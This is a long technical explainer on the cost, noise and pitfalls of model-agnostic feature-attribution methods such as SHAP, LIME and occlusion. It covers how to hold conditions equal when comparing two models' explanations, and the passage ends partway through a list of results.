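Some tasks don't need a complex model. Molnar and colleagues cite a review in which simple models often achieved more than 90% of the predictive power of much more complex ones.

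### What queries cannot establish

An analyst who meets all these conditions still sees only the model's responses to chosen inputs. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, point out that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about other inputs without further assumptions, such as a limit on how fast the score can change. For example, if a model fails on one input in a million, 10,000 random queries have only about a 1% chance of finding a failure.

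Querying a system also doesn't show which part of it produced a decision. A lender might reject some applicants with a fixed rule and score the rest with a model. An outside analyst who sees only the final decision can't tell whether the rule or the model caused a refusal, so they can't say which one the lender should fix.

Casper and colleagues describe an auditor checking whether a chatbot panders to users' political views. An auditor who can only query the model can look for pandering in its conversations. One who can also see the model's activations can test whether they contain enough information to tell a conservative user from a liberal one. If they don't, that is stronger evidence that the chatbot won't treat the two differently. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that methods for reading activations are imperfect and that thoroughly analyzing large models remains an open problem.

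Developers often withhold their models' internals to protect trade secrets and prevent misuse. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their analyses on the developer's servers without being able to copy the weights. Until developers agree to this, outsiders have to rely on querying the model.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least query access to the system. Queries provide evidence about the specific system under audit, which general documentation may not, and they are easy to repeat many times. The paper also says the results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice. That holds only if the auditor queries the same version the public uses, with inputs like those it gets in use.

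## How many predictions does an explanation take?

An explanation can take from a few hundred to more than a hundred million predictions, depending on the technique and the settings the analyst chooses. In the table below, d is the number of features, m the number of altered copies, masks or subsets, B the number of reference cases, n the number of cases in the data, g the number of grid points on a curve, and r the number of shuffles. The examples use d = 20, B = 100, n = 1,000, g = 20 and r = 10.

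| Technique | Predictions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | m | 1,000 for m = 1,000 |
| RISE | m | 4,000 for m = 4,000 |
| Occlusion | positions of the square + 1 | 170 for 13 × 13 positions |
| Exact marginal Shapley values | 2ᵈ · B | 104,857,600 |
| KernelSHAP | m · B | 208,800 for m = 2,088 |
| Permutation importance, all features | n · (1 + d · r) | 201,000 |
| Partial dependence and ICE, all features | n · g · d | 400,000 |
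| ALE, all features | 2 · n · d | 40,000 |
| Global surrogate | n | 1,000 |

The first five counts are for a single case. Averaging KernelSHAP attributions over all 1,000 cases would take 208.8 million predictions. ALE takes few predictions because each case needs them only at the two edges of its own interval.

Anchors and counterfactuals don't take a fixed number of predictions because both methods search. Being 95% confident that a single rule's precision exceeds 95% takes 59 altered inputs, even if they all get the same prediction as the original, and the anchor search tests many rules. A counterfactual search that estimates gradients from predictions needs two predictions per feature at each step, or 40 for 20 features. If the model's output is random, the analyst has to multiply any of these counts by the number of times each prediction is repeated. With 25 repeats, the KernelSHAP example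 grows to 5.2 million predictions.

### Twenty features and 100 reference cases

Twenty features have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 subsets. Each subset requires 100 predictions, one per reference case. By default, the SHAP software samples only 2d + 2,048 subsets, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that is 2,088 subsets, or 0.2% of the total.

| Method | Predictions | Time at 1 ms each | Time at 100 ms each |
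|---|---|---|---|
| All subsets | 104,857,600 | 29 hours | 121 days |
| 2,088 subsets | 208,800 | 3.5 minutes | 5.8 hours |

A small tree ensemble might make a prediction in a millisecond, while a large network could take 100 milliseconds. The same explanation can therefore be quick to compute for the ensemble but slow for the network. Running queries in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the number of predictions.

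### Why exact Shapley values are hard to compute

An analyst who can only query a model can't safely skip any subset. Every subset's score has a nonzero weight in the Shapley formula, so one unexpected score among the unqueried subsets would change the result. Someone who can see the model's structure may find a shortcut. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) works out when one exists.

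For independent features, they proved that Shapley values are as hard to compute as the model's average prediction. One direction is simple: the attributions add up to the prediction minus the average, so anyone who has the attributions can find the average. The other direction recovers the attributions from a small number of averages. For features with two possible values, it works like this:

1. Fix the feature of interest at one of its two values. Let vₖ be the sum of the value function over all subsets containing k of the other features. The Shapley value depends only on the totals v₀ to v_{d−1} for each of the two settings.
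2. Choose a number z > 0. For every other feature, replace the probability p that it matches the explained case with (p + z) / (1 + z).
3. Compute the model's average prediction under the new probabilities and multiply it by (1 + z)ᵈ⁻¹. The result equals v₀ + v₁z + … + v_{d−1}zᵈ⁻¹.
4. Do this for d different values of z. The d linear equations determine the d totals.

With 20 features, this takes 40 averages per feature instead of a million subsets. The averages are easy to compute for linear regressions, decision trees and forests, so exact Shapley values are too. For the probabilities from a logistic regression and for neural networks with sigmoid (S-shaped) units, computing exact Shapley values is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical formula. Every known algorithm for that counting problem takes exponential time in the worst case. The log-odds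 from a logistic regression are a linear function of the features, so attributions for them are easy to compute.

Dependence between features makes the problem harder. Van den Broeck and colleagues also studied the conditional value function with the dataset as the distribution, and showed that the problem is then #P-hard even for a model that just returns one of its features. So no efficient algorithm for trees can compute these values exactly in general, unless #P-hard problems can be solved efficiently.

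These are worst-case results about exact values, and estimates can still be good. But an analyst who compares a forest with a network may be comparing exact marginal Shapley values for the forest with values for the network that usually contain sampling error.

### How the error shrinks

Putting the words of "not bad" back in a random order gives "not" a credit of either −0.1 or 0.7. The average, 0.3, is correct, but any single order is off by 0.4. Averaging over k random orders reduces the typical error to 0.4/√k, which is 0.04 for 100 orders and 0.02 for 400, so halving the error takes four times as many orders. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) points out that the error falls at the same rate for independent samples in general.

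Most studies of estimators report squared error, which under this rule is inversely proportional to the number of predictions. If an estimator has a tenth of the squared error of simple sampling for the same number of predictions, simple sampling would need ten times as many predictions to match it.

Adding subsets doesn't reduce the noise from sampling reference cases, so an analyst with a fixed number of predictions has to divide them between more subsets and more reference cases.

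Simple sampling wastes queries because each comparison of the score with and without a feature gives information about that feature only. KernelSHAP's regression uses every score to estimate every feature's attribution. Newer estimators do the same, but either choose better feature subsets or get more information from the scores.

### Choosing better subsets

KernelSHAP mostly samples very small and very large subsets of features. With 20 features, it draws subsets of size 1 about five times as often as subsets of size 10. Musco and Witter calculated each subset's leverage score, a measure of how much one row of data can influence a regression, and found that it depends only on the subset's size, so sampling by leverage makes every size equally likely. Their method, Leverage SHAP, reduced squared error by about 50% on average compared with the optimized KernelSHAP in the SHAP software.

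They also proved that, for a fixed accuracy and failure probability, a number of queries proportional to d log d is enough for a regression nearly as good as one that uses all the subsets. The error in the attributions depends on how well an additive formula fits the model's scores, and is zero if the fit is perfect. At the same budget, a model with strong interactions can therefore have noisier attributions than a nearly additive one. Someone comparing the two should check the error for each model rather than assume that equal budgets give equal accuracy.

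Another improvement is to query subsets in pairs, each with its complement, the subset containing all the other features. In Musco and Witter's tests, pairing cut the error by a factor of about four or more. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, proved why it helps. Any value function splits into two parts:

v_odd(S) = [ v(S) − v(Sᶜ) ] / 2

v_even(S) = [ v(S) + v(Sᶜ) ] / 2

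Here Sᶜ is the complement of S. Shapley values depend only on the odd part. For "not bad", the two Shapley values sum to the difference between the full and empty texts, 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. They differ from each other by the difference between the texts "not" and "bad", 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, so they are 0.3 and 0.1. Raising the scores of both one-word texts by 0.5 would not change the Shapley values. Without pairing, such irrelevant variation can appear in an estimate as the effect of a feature.

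*PolySHAP* (2026) proves that KernelSHAP with paired subsets is equivalent to fitting a formula that also contains interactions between two features. An analyst can therefore benefit from those terms without fitting them.

### Getting more from each query

Witter and colleagues fit boosted trees to the recorded scores, compute the trees' Shapley values exactly, and then use the samples to estimate a correction for what the trees got wrong. This works because Shapley values are additive:

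φ(v) = φ(t) + φ(v − t)

where t is the tree model. The better the trees imitate the scores, the smaller the part that remains for sampling. With 40 queries per feature, the average squared error was 11 times lower than for permutation sampling, 6.5 times lower than for KernelSHAP and 3.4 times lower than for Leverage SHAP.

The gains varied widely. Compared with Leverage SHAP, the error was 31 times lower on a dataset of adults' incomes but slightly higher on a real-estate dataset. For datasets with 30 or more features, the explained model was a random forest, because exact answers could be computed for it. Trees may imitate a forest more easily than they imitate a network, so these tests may overstate the gain for large networks.

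Fumagalli and colleagues combined the two ideas in an estimator called OddSHAP, which uses trees to find the important interactions and then fits only the odd part. They compared it with other estimators on eight tasks, using about 100 queries per feature. It had the lowest error on the four tasks with 60 or more features and the second lowest on the other four. On a crime dataset with 101 features, its mean squared error was 0.13, compared with 0.56 for the regression-adjusted method, 0.75 for Leverage SHAP and 2.7 for permutation sampling. The regression-adjusted method did best on the two transformer tasks, one with text and one with images.

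These estimators choose their subsets without using the model's outputs. *ShaplEIG* (2026) instead fits a probabilistic model to the outputs so far and queries the subset expected to be most informative about the Shapley values. This requires fewer queries, but choosing them can take hours or even days. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) made the choice up to 1,634 times faster, partly by modelling only the odd part. On average, it was more accurate than non-adaptive estimators given the same total time when each evaluation took at least a tenth of a second and a few thousand evaluations were enough. For a model that takes a millisecond per evaluation, making more queries may still be the better use of the time.

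### Long texts with interactions

A 500-word film review contains 124,750 pairs of words. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that a language model's output often depends on a small number of interactions. It chooses which words to mask using an error-correcting code, a tool from telecommunications for recovering a message from a noisy signal. Here, the message is the set of important interactions. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", the method finds the combination of "never" and "fails", whereas single-word attributions make both words look positive.

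For d features, SPEX needs about C · 2ᵇ · t · log d queries. Kang and colleagues used C = 3, b = 8 and t = 5, which gives 3,840 · log d. Because growth is logarithmic, going from 100 to 1,000 features increases the number of queries by only half. But the number is already high for 100 features, at about 20,000 according to *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025).

Butler and colleagues reduced the number of predictions about tenfold for equally faithful explanations. They found that when a large interaction is important, the smaller ones inside it usually are too. In their tests on sentiment and image captions, more than 80% of the combinations formed by dropping one feature from an important interaction were also among the most important. Boosted trees are good at learning such patterns, so their method, ProxySPEX, fits them to the model's outputs on masked inputs and extracts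 the interactions from the trees. They used between 2 and 8 times d log₂ d predictions, where d is the number of features, or about 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 features.

ProxySPEX reduced running time by less than it reduced queries, because fitting the trees also takes time. For equally faithful explanations, it was about three times as fast as SPEX on a small text model and about five times as fast on a larger image-and-text model.

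ProxySPEX is less suitable for estimating Shapley values precisely. Witter and colleagues report that it is more accurate than KernelSHAP with up to five queries per feature but less accurate at moderate and larger budgets. Its estimates are also not guaranteed to approach the true values as the budget grows.

### Explainers trained once and reused

All of these methods start again for each new case. Musco and Witter mention that, when there are many cases to explain, information from some can be used to reduce the computation needed for others. One way is to train a neural network that takes a case and returns its attributions directly. Once trained, the network needs no further queries to the original model.

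The predictions come at the start, when the explainer is trained. Training on 10,000 cases, with 100 subsets for each case and 100 reference cases for each subset, would take 100 million predictions, as many as 479 KernelSHAP explanations in the running example. A lender that explains thousands of decisions a week would soon need fewer predictions in total than with KernelSHAP. An analyst comparing two models on 50 applicants would need more. Each model needs its own explainer, and training both would take 200 million predictions, compared with 21 million for KernelSHAP.

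A trained explainer also has errors that the analyst can't average away by running it again. If one model's explainer approximates its attributions better than the other's does, the comparison will show differences that come from the explainers. The analyst can check for this by estimating attributions directly for a sample of cases and comparing them with the explainers' output. Retraining the original model usually means retraining its explainer as well.

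### Measured running times

Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, timed explanation methods on eight image classifiers, ranging from a convolutional network to several kinds of transformer. They used the same 1,000 images for every model and a single graphics processor. The times below are averages over the eight models. The last column shows each average multiplied by 8,000, the number of explanations needed to cover every image on every model.

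| Method | Access | Time per explanation | Time for all 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | Gradients | 20.9 ms | 2.8 minutes |
| Grad-CAM | Gradients and activations | 26.5 ms | 3.5 minutes |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients | 479.6 ms | 1.1 hours |
| RISE | Predictions only | 669.9 ms | 1.5 hours |
| LIME | Predictions only | 1,488.1 ms | 3.3 hours |
| Occlusion | Predictions only | 11,011.1 ms | 24.5 hours |

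Occlusion took more than 500 times as long as SmoothGrad. But the ranking among the black-box methods depends heavily on the settings. For example, moving the grey square twice as far at each step cuts the number of positions to about a quarter. The averages also don't show how much longer a method takes on one architecture than on another. An analyst planning a comparison can estimate this by timing a few predictions from each model and multiplying by the number of queries.

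### Noise in a comparison of two models

Suppose income has an attribution of 0.10 in a forest and 0.12 in a network, each with a standard error of 0.01. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.01² + 0.01²), or about 0.014. The gap of 0.02 is only 1.4 standard errors, so it could easily be noise. Doubling the number of predictions for both models would reduce the standard error of the difference to 0.01, making the gap two standard errors, a common threshold. A gap of 0.005 would need 32 times the original number of predictions to reach the same threshold.

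Using the same perturbations for both models is usually a cheaper solution. Imagine a second sentiment classifier that gives "not bad" 0.9, "not" 0.3, "bad" 0.05 and the empty text 0.35. The credit for "not" in each order is:

| Order | First classifier | Second classifier | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" added first | −0.1 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| "not" added second | 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

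Each classifier's credit changes a lot with the order, but the difference between them changes little. If the analyst draws orders separately for each classifier, it takes 907 orders per classifier to bring the standard error of the difference down to 0.02. If both classifiers get the same orders, it takes seven. (With two words the analyst could simply try both orders, but with 20 features that is impossible.)

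In general, the variance of the difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

where A and B are the two estimates. Sharing perturbations helps when the covariance is positive, meaning that subsets which push one estimate too high tend to do the same to the other. That is likely for two accurate models of the same task. If the models respond to the perturbations in opposite ways, sharing makes the difference noisier. It also doesn't cancel random variation in the models' own outputs.

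For KernelSHAP, using the same subsets and reference cases for both models has the same effect as explaining a single function, the first model's score minus the second's. The noise then depends on how the models differ rather than on what they have in common. When a network is compared with a forest whose exact Shapley values are available, the analyst can estimate the attributions of the network's score minus the forest's, then add them to the forest's exact values to estimate the network's. Adaptive estimators normally lose the benefit of sharing because they choose different subsets for each model, but an analyst could run one on the difference in scores.

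The analyst still has to measure the noise that remains. The simplest way is to repeat the whole comparison with new random subsets and see how much the differences vary. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) proposes a bootstrap for KernelSHAP that takes less computation because it estimates the variation by resampling the scores from a single run. In a comparison, the analyst should resample both models' scores for the same subsets together, because resampling them separately would discard the covariance and usually make the difference look less certain than it is.

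## What must be held equal before two models' explanations are compared?

A model-agnostic explanation depends on a model only through the model's predictions for the queried inputs. If a forest and a transformer return the same predictions for those inputs, they get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise.

El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, proved a general version of this. Their argument follows the method from query to query:

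1. The method starts with the same input and the same random numbers for both models, so its first query is the same.
2. Both models return the same prediction, so the method has the same record in both cases. It therefore chooses the same next query, or stops at the same point.
3. This continues to the end, and the same record gives the same explanation.

The argument also covers methods that choose their queries as they go, such as the search for anchors. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls the property implementation invariance and notes that methods using a network's internals can lack it. Score-CAM, for example, makes heatmaps without gradients but uses activations from a chosen layer, so two networks that compute the same function can get different heatmaps.

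If an analyst sends the same queries to two models and gets different explanations, the models must therefore have returned different predictions for at least one queried input. That input may be impossible, though, like the 30 m² flat with seven rooms. El-Mahmoud and colleagues studied network traffic records, in which, for example, a maximum can't be smaller than the corresponding average. They showed that two models can make the same predictions for every input that obeys such rules and still get different explanations because their predictions differ for one input that breaks them.

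### Four models that agree on all the data

Agreement on the collected data is therefore weaker than agreement on the queried inputs. Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, are always equal, with half the cases at (0, 0) and half at (1, 1). The table shows four models' predictions, followed by their Shapley values for the case (1, 1), computed with the data as the reference.

| Model | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | Marginal values | Conditional values |
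|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | (0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | (0, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| x₁ · x₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) |

No test on data from this source could distinguish the four models, however large the test set. The first three still have different marginal values, because calculating those values requires predictions for (1, 0) and (0, 1). Models that make the same predictions on the data can therefore have different explanations. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for trained models.

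The last two models show the reverse problem. They get the same marginal values, but one predicts 0 for (1, 0) and the other predicts 0.5. In this example, the marginal value of x₁ is

0.25 + [ f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) ] / 4

so it depends only on the difference between the two mixed predictions, which is zero for both models. Occlusion would separate them. Replacing either feature with 0 lowers the product from 1 to 0 but the average only from 1 to 0.5. An analyst who keeps the raw predictions can see this without making any more queries.

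### True to the model or true to the data?

The conditional values are the same for all four models because they use only predictions for (0, 0) and (1, 1). Researchers disagree about whether this is a strength.

In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to predict from census data whether people earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on the column for sex. The second model made the same predictions as the first on 98.5% of the data. Its average marginal Shapley value for sex was zero, but the conditional values were similar for both models. Frye and colleagues argued that the marginal values concealed a bias that the second model still had, since it could infer sex from the other columns.

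Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, took the opposite view, calling the conditional version fundamentally unsound from a causal perspective and recommending the marginal one. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) adds that conditional values are highly sensitive to sparse data. For example, if no two applicants in a dataset have the same income, age or debt, any one of these features identifies the applicant. Conditioning on the dataset itself then gives every feature an equal share of the gap between the prediction and the average prediction, whatever the model.

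In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argued that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on the application. Their first example was a logistic regression that predicted whether borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by each kind of Shapley value, then replaced up to ten of them, one at a time, with their averages. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This is expected, because replacing a feature with its average in a linear model removes exactly its marginal Shapley value.

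Their second example used real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients. They simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 of these genes plus noise, and fitted a lasso regression, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group. Ranking genes by conditional value recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal value. A biologist looking for genes to test would want credit spread over the whole group, since the lasso's pick is partly arbitrary.

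The choice of value function determines what a difference between two models' explanations can mean. Marginal values can show that the models respond differently to the same change in input, even one that never occurs in the data, while conditional values can show only that their predictions differ on realistic inputs. Those differences in predictions shrink as the models become more accurate. Frye and colleagues showed that as a model's probabilities approach the true ones, its conditional values come closer to describing how well each feature predicts the outcome. They checked this on a forest that predicted LSD use from the use of ten other drugs. They trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of features, and the accuracy gained from each feature matched the original forest's conditional values.

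Similar conditional values for an accurate forest and an accurate network are therefore weak evidence that the two work alike, because the data would produce that similarity for any accurate model. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) still describes the choice between conditional and marginal values as unsettled and treats them as measuring different quantities. An analyst with enough compute can calculate both. If only the marginal values differ between the models, the models probably differ mainly on inputs outside the data.

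### Eight conditions

Once the analyst has chosen a question, a comparison needs to meet eight conditions.

| Hold equal | Example of a mismatch |
|---|---|
| Input | One model receives age in years, the other an age bracket |
| Features | One explanation scores words, the other scores word pieces |
| Outcome | Each explanation covers its own model's most probable class |
| Score scale | One score is a probability, the other a log-odds |
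| Reference data | Each explanation uses its own model's training data |
| Value function | Path-dependent TreeSHAP for a forest, marginal KernelSHAP for a network |
| Method | LIME for one model, SHAP for the other |
| Settings | Different kernel widths, sample sizes or random draws |

Both models must receive each case in the same form. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, took a trained random forest that predicted income and added a step that replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age bracket. In one version the oldest bracket ran from 44 to 90, so the forest received an age of 67 for everyone in it. Patel proved that KernelSHAP gives the forest with this step exactly the same explanation as it gives the forest alone when the ages in the case and the reference data have already been replaced by midpoints. Preprocessing therefore counts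 as part of the model, and someone who compares a forest that receives exact ages with a network that receives brackets can't attribute the difference in explanations to the architectures.

**Features.** Splitting a feature can change the attributions of the others. When a model scores 1 only if three words are all present, each word gets a Shapley value of 1/3. If the analyst treats two of them as a single phrase, the phrase and the remaining word each get 1/2. This matters for language models because they can divide the same text into different tokens. The analyst should define the features first, for example as whole words, and delete the same words for both models. Adding up token attributions afterwards doesn't fix the problem, because the two words' separate values add up to 2/3, while the phrase gets 1/2.

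The same applies to tables. Patel's forest received 106 columns because each category of occupation, education and so on had its own column. Explaining those columns would have given occupation 15 separate attributions, so Patel explained 12 recognizable features instead.

Both explanations must be for the same outcome. If a random forest calls an animal a wolf and a neural network calls it a husky, explanations of each model's own answer give evidence for two different classes. The analyst should explain the score for "wolf" in both models.

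Models that generate text have many possible outcomes. In an example from *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026), a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir", and its prediction of "noir" depends on both the English sentence and the preceding French words. If both can receive credit, the explanation measures something different than if "Le chien est" is held fixed and only the English words can receive credit. Nguyen tested a language model on 120 questions using Integrated Gradients. When all the preceding text could receive credit, the tokens the model had generated got 29% of it and the question got 25%. A reader might wrongly conclude that the question hardly mattered to the answer.

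Nguyen proposes stating five things with every such explanation: the score, what stays fixed, the output being explained, how the model generates it, and which features can receive credit. Two models will usually write different answers to the same prompt, so to compare the models, an analyst can choose one answer and measure how changes to the prompt affect the probability each model gives it. If each model instead writes a new answer after every change, the output being explained changes along with the input.

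### Probability or log-odds

Changing the score scale alters the attributions even if nothing else changes. One example is a model whose log-odds are −2 + 2x₁ + 3x₂, with the case (1, 1) compared with the reference (0, 0).

| Features set to 1 | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | 0.12 |
| x₁ | 0 | 0.50 |
| x₂ | 1 | 0.73 |
| Both | 3 | 0.95 |

The Shapley values are 2 and 3 in log-odds, and about 0.30 and 0.53 in probability. The probability value for x₁ is 0.30 because the probability rises by 0.38 if x₁ changes first and by 0.22 if it changes second, and 0.30 is the average. Converting log-odds to probability also creates an interaction between the features. Each feature adds the same amount to the log-odds whatever the other's value, but adds less to the probability when the other is already 1.

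Explanation software can return attributions on different scales for different models. *Benchmarking Classical Machine Learning Models for Shading-Fault Detection in Rooftop Photovoltaic Systems* (2026) found that its explanations were in log-odds for logistic regression and XGBoost, a boosted-tree model, but in probability for the other classifiers. It therefore divided each model's attributions by their total. This removes the difference in units, but a feature's share of the total can still depend on the scale. In the example above, x₁ has 40% of the total in log-odds and 36% in probability.

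The output scale can even reverse the sign of an attribution. Suppose a lender's model uses savings and whether the applicant has a guarantor. None of the reference applicants has a guarantor, and half have high savings. A guarantor raises the log-odds of approval from 0 to 1 for someone with low savings but lowers them from 8 to 6 for someone with high savings. For an applicant with high savings and a guarantor, the guarantor's marginal Shapley value is −1.25 in log-odds and +0.06 in probability. The drop from 8 to 6 barely changes a probability that is already close to 1, so the increase for applicants with low savings outweighs it.

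An analyst can't correct this by converting the final attributions, because the order of averaging and converting matters. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) gives an example in which the log-odds are equally likely to be 0 or 4. Their average is 2. The corresponding probabilities, 0.50 and 0.98, average 0.74, which is a log-odds of only 1.05. The analyst has to convert each prediction and then average again.

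An analyst who has saved the predictions can recompute the attributions in log-odds without new queries. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) does this for models whose probabilities are often above 0.95. In its example, removing one of two redundant cues lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8 but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943, so attributions in probability make both cues look minor.

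If every tree in a forest gives a class a probability of 1, the log-odds are infinite, and the analyst has to cap the probability. A cap of 0.999 gives a log-odds of 6.9, and a cap of 0.999999 gives 13.8. This arbitrary choice could double the forest's attributions, but it doesn't affect a network with less extreme predictions. Probability is the safer scale for comparing the two models, but an analyst who uses log-odds can report how the result changes with the cap.

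Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, used a target-matching rule that required all attribution methods compared on the same classifier to explain the same number. For their linear classifier they explained the log-odds, and for their small neural network they explained the output just before its conversion to a probability. They did not treat the two scales as directly comparable. This caution is reasonable even when both scores are nominally log-odds. If one model is overconfident and its log-odds are always twice the other's, all its attributions will be twice as large, even though both models rank cases in the same order.

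### Reference data, value function and settings

Merrick and Taly's loan example showed how far the choice of reference data can change one model's attributions. That choice can also determine whether two models appear to differ. For the models x₁ · x₂ and x₂ at the case (1, 1), the Shapley values with (0, 0) as the reference are (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), respectively. With (1, 0) as the reference, both models get (0, 1), because x₁ has the same value in the case and in the reference. The analyst must use the same reference data for both models, but should also check whether the result holds for another reasonable choice.

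*Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) reports a similar effect for reference data centred on the case being explained. With such data, only functions with strong curvature or symmetry around that case got nonzero Shapley values. Two models with different slopes could therefore both appear not to use a feature.

Two studies that both report "TreeSHAP with default settings" may have used different value functions. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, recent releases of TreeSHAP software default to the marginal version rather than the path-dependent one.

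The settings are everything else that affects the queries, such as the random draws, or how the method summarizes the predictions.

### Explaining the difference between two models

If the two explanations use the same score scale, reference data and value function, subtracting one model's Shapley values from the other's gives the Shapley values of the difference between the models:

φᵢ(f) − φᵢ(g) = φᵢ(f − g)

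To see why, recall that each value function is either a single prediction or an average of predictions over cases that don't depend on the model. Subtracting the averages is the same as averaging the differences:

v_f(S) − v_g(S) = v_{f−g}(S)

The Shapley formula multiplies changes in v by weights that depend only on subset sizes, so the subtraction applies to each term. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) lists the general property, linearity, among the standard properties of Shapley values.

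Because Shapley values add up to the score minus the starting value, the differences add up to

[ f(x) − g(x) ] − [ average of f − average of g ]

If two models give an applicant the same score and have the same average, the differences in the credit each feature receives must add up to zero. Any extra credit for income in one model is balanced by less credit for other features. In the four-model example, the differences for x₁ and x₂ are 0.5 and −0.5.

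The identity also explains why the product and the average had the same marginal values. The product minus the average is 0 on all the data and −0.5 at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Averaged over the reference data, changing either feature first lowers this difference by 0.25, and changing it second raises it by 0.25. These changes cancel, so the difference has a Shapley value of zero for both features, even though the two models are different functions. Someone who wants to know where two models differ should therefore also compare their predictions directly.

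The same subtraction works for occlusion and RISE, and for LIME without its feature-selection step, provided both models receive the same altered inputs. These methods add up scores using weights that don't depend on the model. The subtraction doesn't work for anchors or counterfactuals, because one rule can't be subtracted from another.

The identity compares the same feature in both models. *Shapley in Context* (2026) concludes that comparing different features across different models isn't valid in general. If income has an attribution of 0.3 in a forest and age has 0.2 in a network, it doesn't follow that the forest relies more on income than the network does on age.

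### Ranks, overlap and size

Even if all eight conditions hold, the result depends on how the analyst measures agreement. Suppose two models have these attributions for one loan applicant:

| Feature | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Debt | −0.20 | −0.24 |
| Age | 0.10 | −0.08 |
| Savings | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Years in job | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, defined six measures of agreement, based on interviews with 25 data scientists. They designed them for comparing two methods on one model, but the measures apply equally well to two models. The first four look only at the top k features, ranked by absolute size. With k = 3, they give:

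| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Features in both top threes | 3/3 |
| Rank agreement | Of those, features with the same rank | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | Features in both top threes with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Features with the same rank and sign | 0/3 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation of the two full rankings | 0.8 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of features in the same order | 8/10 |

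The most important difference is probably that age counts for the applicant in one model and against the applicant in the other. When features are ranked by absolute size, feature agreement, rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement do not detect this difference because they ignore signs.

Rank correlation also treats all swaps of neighbouring ranks alike. Swapping savings and years in job lowers it as much as swapping income and debt, although the first swap involves attribution differences of only 0.01. In a long text, where most words have attributions near zero, noise in the order of unimportant words can dominate the result. Top-k overlap avoids this, but its cut-off is arbitrary. Two unrelated rankings of d features also share k/d of their top k on average, which is 25% for the top 5 of 20 features and 71% for the top 5 of 7. With 7 features, an overlap of 75% would therefore be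 close to chance.

Comparing the sizes of attributions uses the most information but requires all the conditions to hold, especially that both models' scores are on the same scale. Dividing each model's attributions by the sum of their absolute values gives shares, which are useful if one model is simply more confident than the other. But using shares also removes real differences in how strongly the two models' scores respond to the inputs.

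Patel's experiment shows how much the choice of measure can matter. Depending on the brackets, rounding people's ages changed the SHAP attribution for age by a median of 2.4 to 59 times as much as rerunning SHAP did. Yet the median rank correlation with the original explanation stayed above 0.979 and the top three features typically stayed the same, so someone who looked only at ranks would have concluded that rounding made almost no difference.

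Patel's reruns gave a noise floor, which is how much an explanation changes when only the random draws change. A comparison of two models needs one too. A rank correlation of 0.8 between a forest's explanations and a network's suggests a real difference if each model's correlation with itself across reruns is 0.99, but not if it is 0.8. In Patel's tests, only two of the six ways of rounding changed LIME's attribution for age by more than its noise floor. The other changes could still be real, because Patel used the same random draws before and after rounding but different ones for the noise floor.

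### Changing only the method

Krishna and colleagues tested how much explanations change when the model and the input stay the same but the method changes. They compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods on tabular, text and image data. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 had encountered disagreements between methods in their work, and 24 thought attribution sizes from different methods were not directly comparable.

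The results varied a lot with the kind of data:

- **Tables:** For a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset about the risk of reoffending, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants.
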